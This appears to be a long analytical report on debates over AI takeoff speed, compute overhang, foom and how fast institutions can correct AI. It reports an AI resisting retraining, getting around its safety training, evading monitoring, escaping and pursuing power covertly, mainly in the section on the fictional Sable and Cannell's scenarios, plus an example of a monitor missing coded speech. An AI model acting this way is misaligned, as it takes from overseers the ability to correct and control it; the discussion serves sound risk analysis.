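Andreessen did accept one risk, that AI would make it easier for people to do harm. He argued that hacking, theft and making biological weapons are already crimes, and that the police should enforce the laws against them. He also wanted governments to use AI for defence, in areas such as computer security and protection against disease. He added that "if a new bad use is identified, we ban that use."

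This briefly states the reassuring belief about correction. Relying on correction is reasonable for fraud, where each case does limited damage and police learn from the early ones, but it would be a poor policy for a harm that is very large the first time. Andreessen partly answers this objection, since he wanted defenders to prevent crimes as well as punish them. Whether they could do so depends on how long attackers have a new capability before defenders can use it well, and he does not estimate that time.

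He also wanted the United States to adopt AI quickly, because he thought the greatest risk was that China would achieve global dominance in it. He proposed to drive AI into the economy and society "as fast and hard as we possibly can". This argument also works for any speed of takeoff. If anything, a fast takeoff makes it stronger, since a lead of a few months would be worth more. But it would also leave less time to check whether the leading system was safe.

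### "Takeoff" in the Techno-Optimist Manifesto

In October 2023 Andreessen wrote that humanity was "poised for an intelligence takeoff" that would raise its abilities to unimagined heights. He defined accelerationism as deliberately driving technology forward to fulfil the Law of Accelerating Returns. This law, proposed by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological advances increase the rate of further advance. Andreessen also wanted to place intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and drive both "to infinity". He listed Beff Jezos and bayeslord first among his "patron saints".

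He describes the upward spiral of technology and markets as having run for hundreds of years, so his call for a takeoff is not necessarily a call for an intelligence explosion. The takeoff also involves people as well as machines. He lists more smart people joining the economy, people working together with machines, and AI improving the abilities of both. He gives no date or duration for the takeoff, and the manifesto does not discuss what happens after AI matches people.

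Elsewhere in the manifesto he writes that "change only happens on the margin", though a lot of change over a large margin can have big results. This is the closest he comes to denying a sudden explosion, but he says it to explain why he is not a utopian and does not apply it to AI. Even applied to AI, the claim would limit the size of each step, not how often steps come. A marginal improvement of 1% a day compounds to about a 38-fold improvement after a year.

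One of his moral claims supports a fast takeoff more clearly. He wrote that any deceleration of AI would cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. If a superintelligence could prevent a million deaths a year that AGI could not, then by this reasoning an eight-year takeoff would result in seven million more deaths than a one-year takeoff. Andreessen did not draw this conclusion, and he could reject it by saying that a rushed takeoff would kill more people than it saved. But then he would have to weigh the risks of going faster against the benefits, and the manifesto opposes deceleration without doing so.

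Of these early accelerationist writers, Andreessen comes closest to welcoming a fast takeoff, but he, Jezos and bayeslord neither asked for superintelligence within months of AGI nor rejected it. It would be a mistake to say that the whole movement believed in a slow takeoff in 2022 and 2023, or that it wanted a fast one.

### Altman's four quadrants

Altman's essay came out in February 2023, before either of Andreessen's. He asked two questions that Andreessen's essays don't address, whether AGI would come soon or later and whether more powerful systems would follow it quickly or slowly. Combining the answers gives four cases.

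| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI soon** | Altman's safest case. Little unused hardware has built up, and people can learn from each system before the next. | People have little time to prepare before AGI and little time to respond after it. |
| **AGI later** | People have time both before and after AGI, but Altman thinks a long wait makes a slow takeoff less likely. | People have years to prepare, but not with systems like the ones that eventually arrive. |

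The descriptions in the other three cells follow from Altman's argument, but he did not spell them out. The bottom left cell looks better than the top left one, since it offers the same time after AGI and more time before it. His preference for the top left therefore makes sense only if the date and the speed are linked, so that people who wait are likely to end up in the bottom right.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the strength of that link. Suppose things go well 80% of the time in a slow takeoff and 40% of the time in a fast one. Suppose also takeoff has a 60% chance of being slow if AGI comes soon but only 40% if it comes later. The overall chance of success is then 64% for AGI soon and 56% for AGI later, so Altman is right. But if the extra years of preparation add ten percentage points to the chance of success in both kinds of late takeoff, the figure for AGI later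 rises to 66%, and waiting is better. Altman gave no numbers, and nobody knows the real ones.

He also explained why he preferred a slow takeoff. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he argued that releasing a series of gradually better systems lets people see what AI does well and badly while the stakes are still fairly low. They can then adapt the economy and pass regulations. He thought experts had usually been wrong about AI, so it was better to learn from systems in use than to plan everything beforehand. He wanted to avoid having only one chance to get something right.

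This resembles the accelerationists' confidence in adaptation, but Altman attached conditions. He wanted independent audits before new systems were released, and thought the most advanced projects might need to agree to limit the growth rate of computing power used for new models. He also wanted governments to have information about the largest training runs. He wrote that OpenAI would act as though the risks were existential and would change its approach to releasing models if the dangers came to outweigh the benefits. Jezos and bayeslord oppose this sort of control from above in principle, and Andreessen would count a limit on growth as deceleration.

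Altman titled a later essay "The Gentle Singularity". *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, took the title to suggest that superintelligence would be big but manageable. The title may also suggest a slower pace for the last stages than Altman expected in 2023.

### The compute overhang in numbers

The link between an early date and a slow takeoff depends largely on compute overhang. The computing power of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year between 2019 and 2025. If the computing power available for AI grows at that rate, it would have increased about sixfold in the two years after Altman wrote his essay, and would increase about 16-fold over three years.

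Two hypothetical worlds start with the same AI and hardware. In the first, developers use new hardware as soon as it is available. In the second, they stop developing AI for three years while factories keep making hardware.

| Time from the start | Computing power available | Used without a delay | Used with a three-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
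| 2 years | 6.3 | 6.3 | 1 |
| 3 years | 15.6 | 15.6 | 1, then a rapid rise towards 15.6 |

When the delay ends, developers in the second world have about 16 times as much computing power as their last system used. If they take six months to put it all to work, they will go through three and a half years of ordinary hardware growth at seven times the usual pace. They would skip the systems that people in the first world studied for a year or more at each level, which is what Altman wanted to avoid.

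If each doubling of computing power improves an AI by roughly the same amount, a sixteenfold increase brings four such improvements rather than making the AI sixteen times as capable. That could be unremarkable or very dangerous, depending on where the AI started. It might just make a system well below human level a better assistant, but it might be enough to start the feedback loop if the system could already almost do AI research by itself.

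The table also shows that the second world never has more advanced AI than the first. It has three more years with the old system, while the first world spends those years with systems 2.5 and 6.3 times as powerful. Whether the delay is a good idea depends on which is more useful. If safety researchers learn mostly from the newest systems, the first world is better. If they already have years of unfinished work on the old system, or if legislators need the time to pass laws whatever the AI is like, the second may be better.

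### What has to be true for the argument to work

The argument depends on hardware continuing to improve at the same rate while AI development stands still. But companies build AI supercomputers to develop and sell AI. If they were barred from training larger models for three years, many of them would order fewer chips. If growth fell to 1.4 times a year, for example, the total after three years would be 2.7 times the original rather than 16. The delay would still produce some overhang, but much less than Altman feared.

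A rule that limits how much computing power developers can use, but not how many chips factories can make, delays development while unused hardware builds up. Altman suggested limiting the growth of computing power used for new models, which might create the overhang he was worried about. A limit on making or buying advanced chips would not have this effect, but it would be harder to agree on and would also affect people who use the chips for other things.

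Readers in the discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* found that they meant different things by "overhang". One thought the argument was backwards. In 2023 companies could still have spent far more on computing than they did, so if AGI had come very soon, there would have been plenty of room to expand. If a company trained the first AGI for $100 million and others could quickly find $10 billion for the next one, they could use 100 times as much computing power almost at once, as much as five years of hardware growth at 2.5 times a year would provide.

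Another reader thought Altman meant a long halt in research. After ten years of better chips, someone might be able to run AGI on a small cluster or even a laptop. Waiting increases the overhang from better hardware but reduces the overhang from unspent money, because companies have time to raise spending towards the limit of what they can afford. Which effect is larger depends on the year, and the hardware effect becomes more important as spending approaches that limit.

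The size of the overhang also depends on what is holding AGI back. If researchers lack an essential idea, finding it earlier would leave less hardware to exploit. The first reader noted that this scenario requires algorithms to improve in jumps, which many people had thought unlikely. If the methods are nearly good enough and developers mainly need more computing power, AGI will arrive when they have enough, and there may be little overhang whether that happens in 2027 or 2037.

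### The trouble with building more chips

Altman later set out to raise money to manufacture AI chips. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts this with his claim that short timelines lead to a slower takeoff. A reader in the earlier discussion had asked why someone worried about a compute overhang would want chips made faster, and saw that wish as a sign that the argument was a rationalization.

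A possible defence is that an overhang consists of unused hardware, and OpenAI would use these chips immediately. But the chips would still affect the speed of takeoff. Suppose that AGI needs ten times the computing power of today's largest system. If available computing power grows 2.5 times a year, AGI arrives after about two and a half years. If more factories raise the growth to three times a year, it arrives after about two years and one month. Hardware then grows ninefold in the next two years instead of about sixfold, so takeoff is also faster.

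In a discussion of the same essay on LessWrong, also titled *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, a commenter distinguished cheaper computing, more spending and better algorithms as three ways to speed up progress towards AGI. The commenter regarded the falling cost of computing as more or less inevitable. On that view, hardware growth from cheaper chips would continue through a delay, but the growth from spending, which Altman's plan would have increased, is up to the companies and their investors.

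Hardware in use now can also become available later. Davidson's 100 million copies of the first AGI would run on part of the hardware that trained it, which the developers would have been using until training ended. This is probably the most serious problem for Altman's argument, because using hardware as it is produced does not remove the stock that an AGI could exploit.

Some readers in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* doubted that hardware would determine how fast takeoff would be. One thought Altman was ignoring the chance that an AGI would enter a fast takeoff for internal reasons nobody could discern. Another, who knew Yudkowsky's arguments well, found his version of foom grossly implausible, and a third put the chance of a fast takeoff at 1–5%. If the speed depends mainly on how the AI itself works, starting early only makes takeoff begin sooner and does not slow it down.

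OpenAI did not always act as though moving sooner was safer, either. One reader pointed out that its paper on GPT-4 describes delaying the model's release to avoid speeding up the AI race.

The coordinated slowdown that Altman expected near AGI would also let unused hardware build up. With computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, a six-month pause would leave developers with about 1.6 times as much as before. That increase is fairly small compared with the benefit of six months of work on a system close to AGI, so even someone who fully accepts the overhang argument can support a short pause near AGI.

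## What "foom" stood for in the arguments of 2023 to 2025

Altman worried about a fast takeoff but didn't describe one in detail. Two months after his essay, Jacob Cannell, an engineer who had spent years on neuroscience and deep learning, described one in order to argue against it. His *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (April 2023) lays out what he took to be Yudkowsky's standard story. In that story, a team discovers the key to intelligence and builds a human-level AGI. The AGI rewrites its own source code, which makes it better at rewriting its code, and its intelligence per dollar rises by many factors of ten. It then invents powerful nanotechnology and kills everyone "within a matter of days or even hours".

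Cannell's version is narrower than what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. Yudkowsky allowed for weeks as well as hours, and said his core argument would still hold if takeoff took two years. Cannell leaves out the longer times and puts the killing in the same few days as the self-improvement. His version is also the easiest to attack, because it requires the AI to achieve the most in the least time.

### The assumptions Cannell attacked

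Cannell thought the story depended on four assumptions:

- The human brain is inefficient hardware. Yudkowsky had put its computation at about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit.
- The brain's software is a mess that evolution threw together, so a competent designer could do far better.
- There is enormous room to improve both hardware and software, especially through nanotechnology.
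- Possible minds differ so widely that an AI's would almost certainly be alien to ours.

Cannell argued that a self-improving AI has little left to gain if the brain is already close to what physics allows. The last assumption is about motive. If it is false, an AGI might improve very quickly and still not want to kill anyone. Cannell rejected all four assumptions. Against the last, he argued that language models partly copy human minds, including their biases and their trouble multiplying numbers, because developers train them on human writing.

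His physics was controversial, and another LessWrong writer published a rebuttal the same month. His argument about training is more relevant to takeoff speed. He estimated that a human brain performs between 10^23 and 10^25 operations in thirty years of learning. He expected AGI to need roughly as much computing power as the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and superintelligence to need far more. An AI cannot avoid that computation by editing a few files. If its own training took three months, a successor that needs ten times as much computation will take thirty months on the same machines, or three months on ten times as many.

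A better training method would shorten this. Cannell allowed for some improvement in software but doubted that anyone, human or AI, would find a method dramatically better than neural networks. The main uncertainty in his case is that nobody has shown how far current methods are from the best possible one.

### A brain the size of a factory

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that these assumptions were not necessary. Even if Cannell was right about efficiency, a superintelligence could "just make a brain the size of a factory", and it could also run faster than a brain. Another commenter recalled a comparison between birds and jets. A bird may use fewer calories per mile, but a jet is still better if what matters is top speed or the number of passengers.

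Cannell answered that brute force has limits too. A typical power station produces about a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million AI chips, and he believed that Nvidia was making fewer than 100,000 of its best ones a year. An argument based on one year's chip production goes out of date quickly, and Cannell accepted that the longer term looked different. A brain runs on about 10 watts, so with hardware that efficient, the same power station could run 100 million artificial minds.

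Habryka's factory is a good reason to think AI could far surpass people without being more efficient than a brain. But factories take a long time to build, so his reply does not revive the case for a takeoff within hours. Cannell's argument makes such a fast takeoff improbable but leaves slower routes open. One reader who had pressed him on this concluded that anyone predicting a sudden improvement of more than a hundredfold on an AI's existing hardware should first have to answer Cannell's argument. Cannell largely agreed with this reader's final summary of his position, that developers could train an AI a bit smarter than people but that it could not suddenly become about a million times better on the same machines.

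He thought a fast foom was possible but unlikely, but he still wrote that AGI is obviously dangerous. If AGI did cause human extinction, he expected it to do so by gradually outcompeting people economically.

### Was it a caricature?

Cannell picked the most extreme version of foom, but he did not make it up. Yudkowsky himself gave an estimate of weeks or hours, and the foreword to his collected debate with Hanson equates foom with AIs improving their own capabilities "very quickly". In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier (2025) notes that Yudkowsky once predicted AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and that it has in fact spent plenty of time there. In 2023, one of his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, was still saying that an AGI capable of science would probably far outperform people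 immediately or very soon.

Even so, it was never the only version. LessWrong's *Intelligence explosion* defines the term as fast and consistent returns, over an extended period, on an AI's investment in its own intelligence. The stereotypical way to get those returns is for the AI to rewrite its code, but the entry also mentions seizing computers across the internet and solving protein folding to build tiny computers. It uses "hard takeoff" only for a strong version in which progress speeds up to "the characteristic timescale of transistors".

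Critics had a practical reason to concentrate on Yudkowsky. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) want to answer people who say their work will destroy the world, but they find no single text that unites the AI safety community. They therefore treat the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, as the nearest thing to a canonical case. That choice is sensible, but many people who worry about AI never agreed with Yudkowsky about foom. Collier, one of them, calls it probably the most controversial premise in the whole community.

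How much a refutation of foom should reassure someone depends on how dangerous they think the other paths to AGI are. Suppose, using invented figures, that a sudden explosion has a 20% chance of happening and a 90% chance of ending in disaster if it does. If the other paths have a 20% chance of disaster, the overall risk is 34%, and proving the explosion impossible reduces it to 20%. If they have only a 0.1% chance, the same proof reduces the risk from about 18% to 0.1%. So an accelerationist who has a separate argument that the other paths are safe can reasonably find a refutation of foom very reassuring. But refuting foom does not itself establish that those paths are safe, and it is a mistake to treat it as if it did.

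### What the picture left out

Foom leaves out the wide range of takeoffs between hours and decades. One participant in the discussion of Cannell's posts expected people and AI systems to build the first few self-improved generations together, with each taking a few months and less than doubling performance. This person worried mainly about a hundredfold improvement over six to twelve months, whereas some stories of foom describe a ten-thousandfold or greater improvement in the first few days. A hundredfold improvement takes nearly seven doublings, so the later generations would have to arrive much faster than the early ones, though none would have to arrive overnight.

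Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, considers a century of technological progress in a few years. They warn that people would by default have no time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error". MacAskill's best guess is milder than some other forecasts. He expects three to five years' worth of progress, at the current rate, in the year after AI takes over all AI research. If superintelligence required another ten years' worth of progress from that point, it would arrive two to three and a half years later. Cannell's objections hardly apply to such a forecast, because it leaves time for many training runs.

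The arguments also overlooked the possibility of fast progress without a jump. MacAskill is again an example, since Alex M and Duncan B (2026), in *Book Review*, an article on an Australian communist website, report that he thinks development may be very fast but rejects the idea of a sudden leap. An accelerationist who points to smooth benchmark curves is therefore not disagreeing with him.

Foom involves a single AI, as "local" implied in Yudkowsky's original definition. MIRI's Max Harms sees no reason why several AIs could not take off more or less in parallel, and wrote a novel with that premise in 2016. Harms (2025) points out in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that Yudkowsky and Soares also consider thousands of superhuman AIs around the world, all waiting for the day when a change of strategy would succeed. Anyone who expects rival AIs to keep one another in check has to address this possibility,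 because one AI might gain something by exposing another's plans, but there is no guarantee that any will. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is hard to predict whether one AI will dominate.

An AI does not need to improve itself to be dangerous. Cannell granted that an AGI could kill much of humanity with advanced biotechnology, such as an engineered virus, although he expected this to be hard and to get harder every year. An AI could design such a virus without being able to rewrite its own code. He also expected AIs that wanted power to pursue it covertly, and thought people would remain useful to them as workers. Neither a virus attack nor a covert pursuit of power requires a takeoff within hours.

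### "Soon", "fast" and "sudden" in warnings about AI

People who warned about AI made it harder to distinguish artificial general intelligence (AGI) from superintelligence. For example, Alex M and Duncan B describe AGI as "otherwise known as Superintelligent AI" and add that it may arrive soon at the current rate of development. If the two are the same thing, no time passes between them, so a forecast that AGI is near becomes a forecast of an instant takeoff, without anyone having argued for one.

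Specialists sometimes do this in a milder form. Collier writes that many safety researchers expect AI systems soon to "match or exceed human intelligence". That is a fair summary, but it puts matching and exceeding human intelligence together, and takeoff is the period between the two. The phrase would be equally true if a system that matches people arrived in 2028 and one that far exceeds them arrived in 2029 or in 2040. A reader who hears it often enough could easily conclude that if takeoff isn't fast, timelines can't be short, and the reverse. Then if AGI arrives and the world does not end that year, the warning will seem to have been wrong.

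Writers also conflate "fast" with "sudden". LessWrong's entry describes a hard takeoff as "a very dramatic leap in capability very quickly", which combines a claim about the shape of progress with one about its speed. Collier defines fast takeoff as the belief that AI will progress "rapidly and sharply" to superhuman ability. David Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and a critic of the singularity hypothesis, similarly presents it as starting with self-improving AI and ending in a "fundamental discontinuity in human history". A discontinuity in history is different from a discontinuity in AI. Steam engines improved gradually over many decades, and life in industrial countries still became unrecognisable.

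### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published a book arguing that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like the current ones, everyone on Earth will die. It includes a story about how this might happen. Several reviewers, including some who were worried about AI, thought the argument relied on an unacknowledged sudden jump.

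The book says that humanity will get only one attempt at making a superintelligence safe, and will fail because it cannot learn from its mistakes. Collier replied that this makes sense only if existing AIs are so unlike the superintelligence that studying them teaches us nothing. If progress is "relatively fast and continuous", she thought, people would still get more than one attempt. Yudkowsky responded that his arguments did not depend on a fast takeoff, and Collier disagreed.

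Collier's wording changed during the argument. In the version of her review that Harms quotes, she complains that the book never explains why it expects "an intelligence explosion". In a later version, the unexplained expectation is "fast takeoff". In a comment on Harms's reply, she wrote that she had tried in several drafts to distinguish these ideas, had settled on the most extreme formulation, and now thought it inaccurate. She still maintained that the book needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems. Someone could accept any one of these three claims and reject the other two, but her drafts show how easily even a careful writer can substitute one for another.

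MacAskill similarly objected to "an implicit assumption of a future discontinuity in AI progress", in a passage that Alex M and Duncan B quote. He thought the book skipped the crucial period, when AI goes from roughly human level to strong superintelligence and people could put vast amounts of AI labour into making the next generation safe. The opening post of the online discussion *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* observed that several reviewers had found the same gap, while the book's authors maintained that people could not make AI safe even if progress was gradual.

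Harms defended the book. He agreed that MIRI had talked about rapid self-improvement for years, and that Yudkowsky still thinks it at least somewhat likely. But the AI in the book's story cannot improve itself much, and does not become vastly superintelligent until well after people have lost control. The story was written that way to show that the book's argument doesn't need foom. Harms also argued that a predictable curve need not be a gentle one, since *AI 2027* extended existing trends and arrived at an intelligence explosion.

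### Is there a jump in the story?

In the story, a company called Galvanic has its new AI, Sable, think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable realises that it wants new skills, finds a way around its safety training and makes a plan to escape. Collier described Sable as waking up overnight with a completely new ability and desire, and carrying out a plan to take over the world within months.

A defender of the book replied that the desire was not new, since the book says that in 2024 AI models were already thinking about how to avoid retraining. On this reading, Sable has the same drives as earlier models and is now capable enough to act on them. Human engineers made it more capable through improvements such as letting it do much more thinking in parallel and reason in long lists of numbers instead of English. The defender thought the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 had involved about three advances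 with similarly large effects, but that the real world would probably be a bit more continuous than the story.

Another commenter thought Collier had a detail wrong but that her point still held. During the night, Sable develops a new way of thinking that makes it more capable and also defeats the company's monitoring. That is a sudden jump, whether or not Sable had thought of escaping before. Spreading the change over a year would have made a better case for gradual danger, even if a story has to put the decisive change somewhere.

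The same commenter then gave an example of how monitoring could fail without any jump in ability. An earnest AI has an overseer with no sense of humour. If the AI starts to use sarcasm, its words will look much the same while their meaning changes, and the overseer may not notice. A chart of the AI's abilities would show nothing unusual. The example is probably the best answer to the reviewers, but it supports only the claim that safeguards might fail, and a company that expected the problem could look for it.

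### One attempt or several

Harms compared superintelligence to an asteroid spotted too late for a second try at deflecting it. Engineers already know a lot about spacecraft that is useful, but they still get only one attempt, because a miss kills everyone. This would be true even if the asteroid were similar to things they had dealt with before. Harms accepted that people can learn from weaker AIs, but he thought that surviving a weak AI's failed takeover attempt would not amount to experience with an AI that could succeed.

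The comparison answers Collier's claim that continuous progress means several attempts, but it gives less support to the book's claim that the attempt will fail. If engineers could practise on a harmless asteroid of nearly the same size, they would have a much better chance with the dangerous one, and continuous progress might provide that sort of practice.

Someone else at MIRI offered another comparison, with a ruler who thinks a general can never stage a coup because the army grows by only one soldier a day. The army will eventually be large enough anyway, and the general's loyalty until then will be little evidence of what happens next. This is a good example of a smooth increase in power with an abrupt result. But a ruler can count soldiers, and could stop adding them while the army was still clearly too small for a coup. Developers cannot do the same with AI unless they know roughly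 how capable a dangerous system would be.

Collier doubted that any fixed level of intelligence would be enough for a takeover. Biologists had told her that the bioengineering in stories like this would need many slow real-world experiments, however clever the AI. She also thought the outcome would depend on how people responded, including those working with other AIs, just as the number of soldiers needed for a coup depends on who is guarding the palace. If she is right, people can make a takeover harder by preparing for it, which is a reason to be hopeful and to start early.

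By the end, her main objection was to the book's certainty. She thought there was a strong argument that people might be fine because progress would be gradual, and she said she would have agreed with a book claiming an unacceptably high chance that everyone would die. Harms thought catastrophe was the most likely outcome even if progress was relatively slow. MacAskill is more optimistic and has put the existential risk from AI at between 1% and 10%. They disagree widely about the odds, but none of them thinks that ruling out a sudden jump would make AI safe.

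## Whether gradual change leaves time to correct mistakes, 2025

Even if AI improves gradually, people may be too slow to fix a serious problem before it does permanent harm. Whether they are depends on how much more capable AI becomes during the correction lag, the time before an effective response is in place. If some measure of capability doubles every *D* months and the lag is *L* months, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) during the lag.

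Whether a one-year lag is long therefore depends on how quickly capability doubles. If capability doubles every two years, it grows by about 40% during the lag, and a response to the old systems will probably suit the new ones. If it doubles every three months, it grows 16-fold. The formula also gives the longest workable lag. If a response still works on systems up to four times as capable as the ones that prompted it, it has to be in force within two doublings, which means eight months at a four-month doubling time and four years at a two-year one.

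### Eighteen months in Illinois

A new Illinois law provides a real lag for the formula. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The law makes Illinois the first state to require independent audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI. It takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, this gives developers some time to build compliance programmes. The audits become mandatory just under 18 months after the signing.

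| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth over the lag |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.5 | about 23 times |
| 7 months | 2.6 | about 6 times |
| 24 months | 0.75 | about 1.7 times |

The first two doubling times come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which each model succeeds 50% of the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The 24-month doubling time is a slower pace invented for comparison.

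Suppose the best model could do half of all two-hour tasks on the day Pritzker signed the bill. When the audit requirement starts, the best model could do half of all 45-hour tasks if progress follows the fastest of these rates, or half of all three-and-a-half-hour tasks if it follows the slowest.

This illustration does not measure danger, which doesn't rise in proportion to how long an AI can work. An AI that can work on a program for 45 hours might be no more dangerous than one that can work for two, or it might be the first that can carry out a large cyberattack without help.

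### Which doubling time to use

METR's figures come mostly from tasks that a computer can mark. When METR tried tasks that need more judgement, the models did worse. For example, METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that AI is improving far more slowly at real work inside AI companies than METR's chart suggests. He finds that the length of research tasks OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much less between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted.

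Progress looks faster in OpenAI's figures when it is measured at lower success rates. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

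The right measure depends on the problem. A hospital that wants to replace a clerk needs an AI that almost never fails, so the slower measure is more useful for predicting when that will happen. The faster measure is probably the better guide to misuse, because an attacker can often try again. If each attempt has a 23% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 93%.

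The doubling time may also shrink during the lag. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If the pace doubled halfway through the 18-month Illinois lag, a doubling time of seven months would fall to three and a half, and total growth over the lag would be about 14-fold instead of sixfold.

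Better data may not settle the matter soon. In another METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### What the 18 months leaves out

The full correction lag in Illinois is longer than 18 months. It also includes the time legislators took to notice a problem and agree on a bill, the time developers will need to act on what auditors find, and the time it takes to correct the law itself. The engrossed text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one Pritzker signed, requires a state agency to report on safety incidents and recommend any changes to the law by January 1, 2029, about 30 months after the signature. At a four-month doubling time, task length would grow about 180-fold over those 30 months.

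The date is also uncertain. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would have barred states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary in November of a revised version that would let stronger state laws stand. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month.

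Other parts of the law work much faster. The engrossed text gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they have good reason to think it has happened. Task length grows by less than 2% in that time, even if it doubles every four months. The law also ages slowly because it requires each large developer to write its own safety framework, review it every year and follow it, rather than listing the dangers of 2026 models. An audit in 2028 will therefore cover the models of 2028. A rule that banned particular abilities would go out of date much sooner.

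### How institutions could stop needing people

The discussion so far has assumed that the lag in people's response stays fixed while AI improves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to think that people could also become less able to respond over time. Its argument does not require a sudden jump in AI capabilities or an AI that plots against anyone.

Christiano made a similar argument in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. In one of his scenarios, AI becomes very good at pursuing whatever people can measure, such as profits or reported crime, and society slowly loses the ability to steer towards things it can't measure. Christiano expected a slow takeoff by his own test, so he evidently did not think one was safe.

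Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, governments and cultures now serve people reasonably well, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems on purpose when they vote or choose what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems need human work and thought to run. A company that treats its staff badly enough loses them, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers who will follow orders.

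AI then begins to replace people wherever it is cheaper or better. Each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it, and a company that refuses may lose out to one that doesn't. But each replacement also leaves the institution with slightly less to lose by ignoring people. A state that relies on income tax has a strong reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. A state that gets most of its money from taxing AI companies has less reason to do so. This can harm citizens without anyone deciding to harm them, because the state still responds to its incentives, and those have less and less to do with its citizens.

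The losses then reinforce one another. Companies that need few workers can lobby for rules that favour automation, and a government that depends on their taxes is inclined to listen. AI may also write much of what voters read about these rules. Today people can use one system to correct another, for instance by voting for a party that will restrain companies, but this stops working if they are losing influence over all these systems at once. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually be unable to obtain enough resources even to survive.

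### Why nobody might raise the alarm

People could lose influence while getting richer. In an invented example, the economy grows by 10% a year, and workers' share of output starts at 60% and falls by three percentage points each year.

| Year | Total output | Workers' share | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| 5 | 161 | 45% | 72 |
| 10 | 259 | 30% | 78 |
| 15 | 418 | 15% | 63 |
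| 18 | 556 | 6% | 33 |

An official who judged by wages would see no fall until year 11. By then workers would receive only 27% of output, and a strike would threaten much less of the economy than at the start. Because the process began in year 0, the correction lag would already be 11 years before anyone had proposed a response. The workers' share also never falls unusually fast in any one year, and anyone asking for action in year 4 would have to explain why it was urgent when wages had just risen.

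Wages are not people's only income, however. If most people owned shares in AI companies, or if governments handed out part of the profits, they could live well without working. Kulveit and colleagues would worry about whether such payments would last, since recipients would have little bargaining power. Pensioners are some evidence against this worry, because they do little paid work yet have a great deal of political influence in many countries. But their states still depend on their children's work, so we can't infer much from them about a state that needs hardly anybody's work.

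*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a different objection, that scenarios like this one combine gradual human disempowerment with uninterrupted progress in AI, though the two may be incompatible. Mass unemployment could reduce the spending that pays for AI, or bring to power a government that restricts it. This is a good reason not to treat the process as inevitable, but it is less persuasive about the early years in the table, when wages are rising and few people have a reason to interrupt the process.

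### The case for correcting AI by using it

Accelerationists can reply that technology becomes safe mainly through widespread use rather than through laws. Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues that planes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because large numbers of people used them, found out what went wrong, and fixed it in the next version. In his account, thinking about the dangers in advance or experimenting in a laboratory achieved much less, so a halt would mostly interrupt the process that produces safety. He thinks AI is following the same pattern, since language models have become better at doing what users want and at keeping to their safety guidelines.

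Companies can also respond much sooner than legislatures. Customers can leave a faulty product the day it fails, and competitors have a strong incentive to offer a better one. If a developer withdraws a bad update within three days, AI will have hardly changed in that time, whichever doubling time is right. If most problems can be corrected this quickly, the 18 months in Illinois matter very little.

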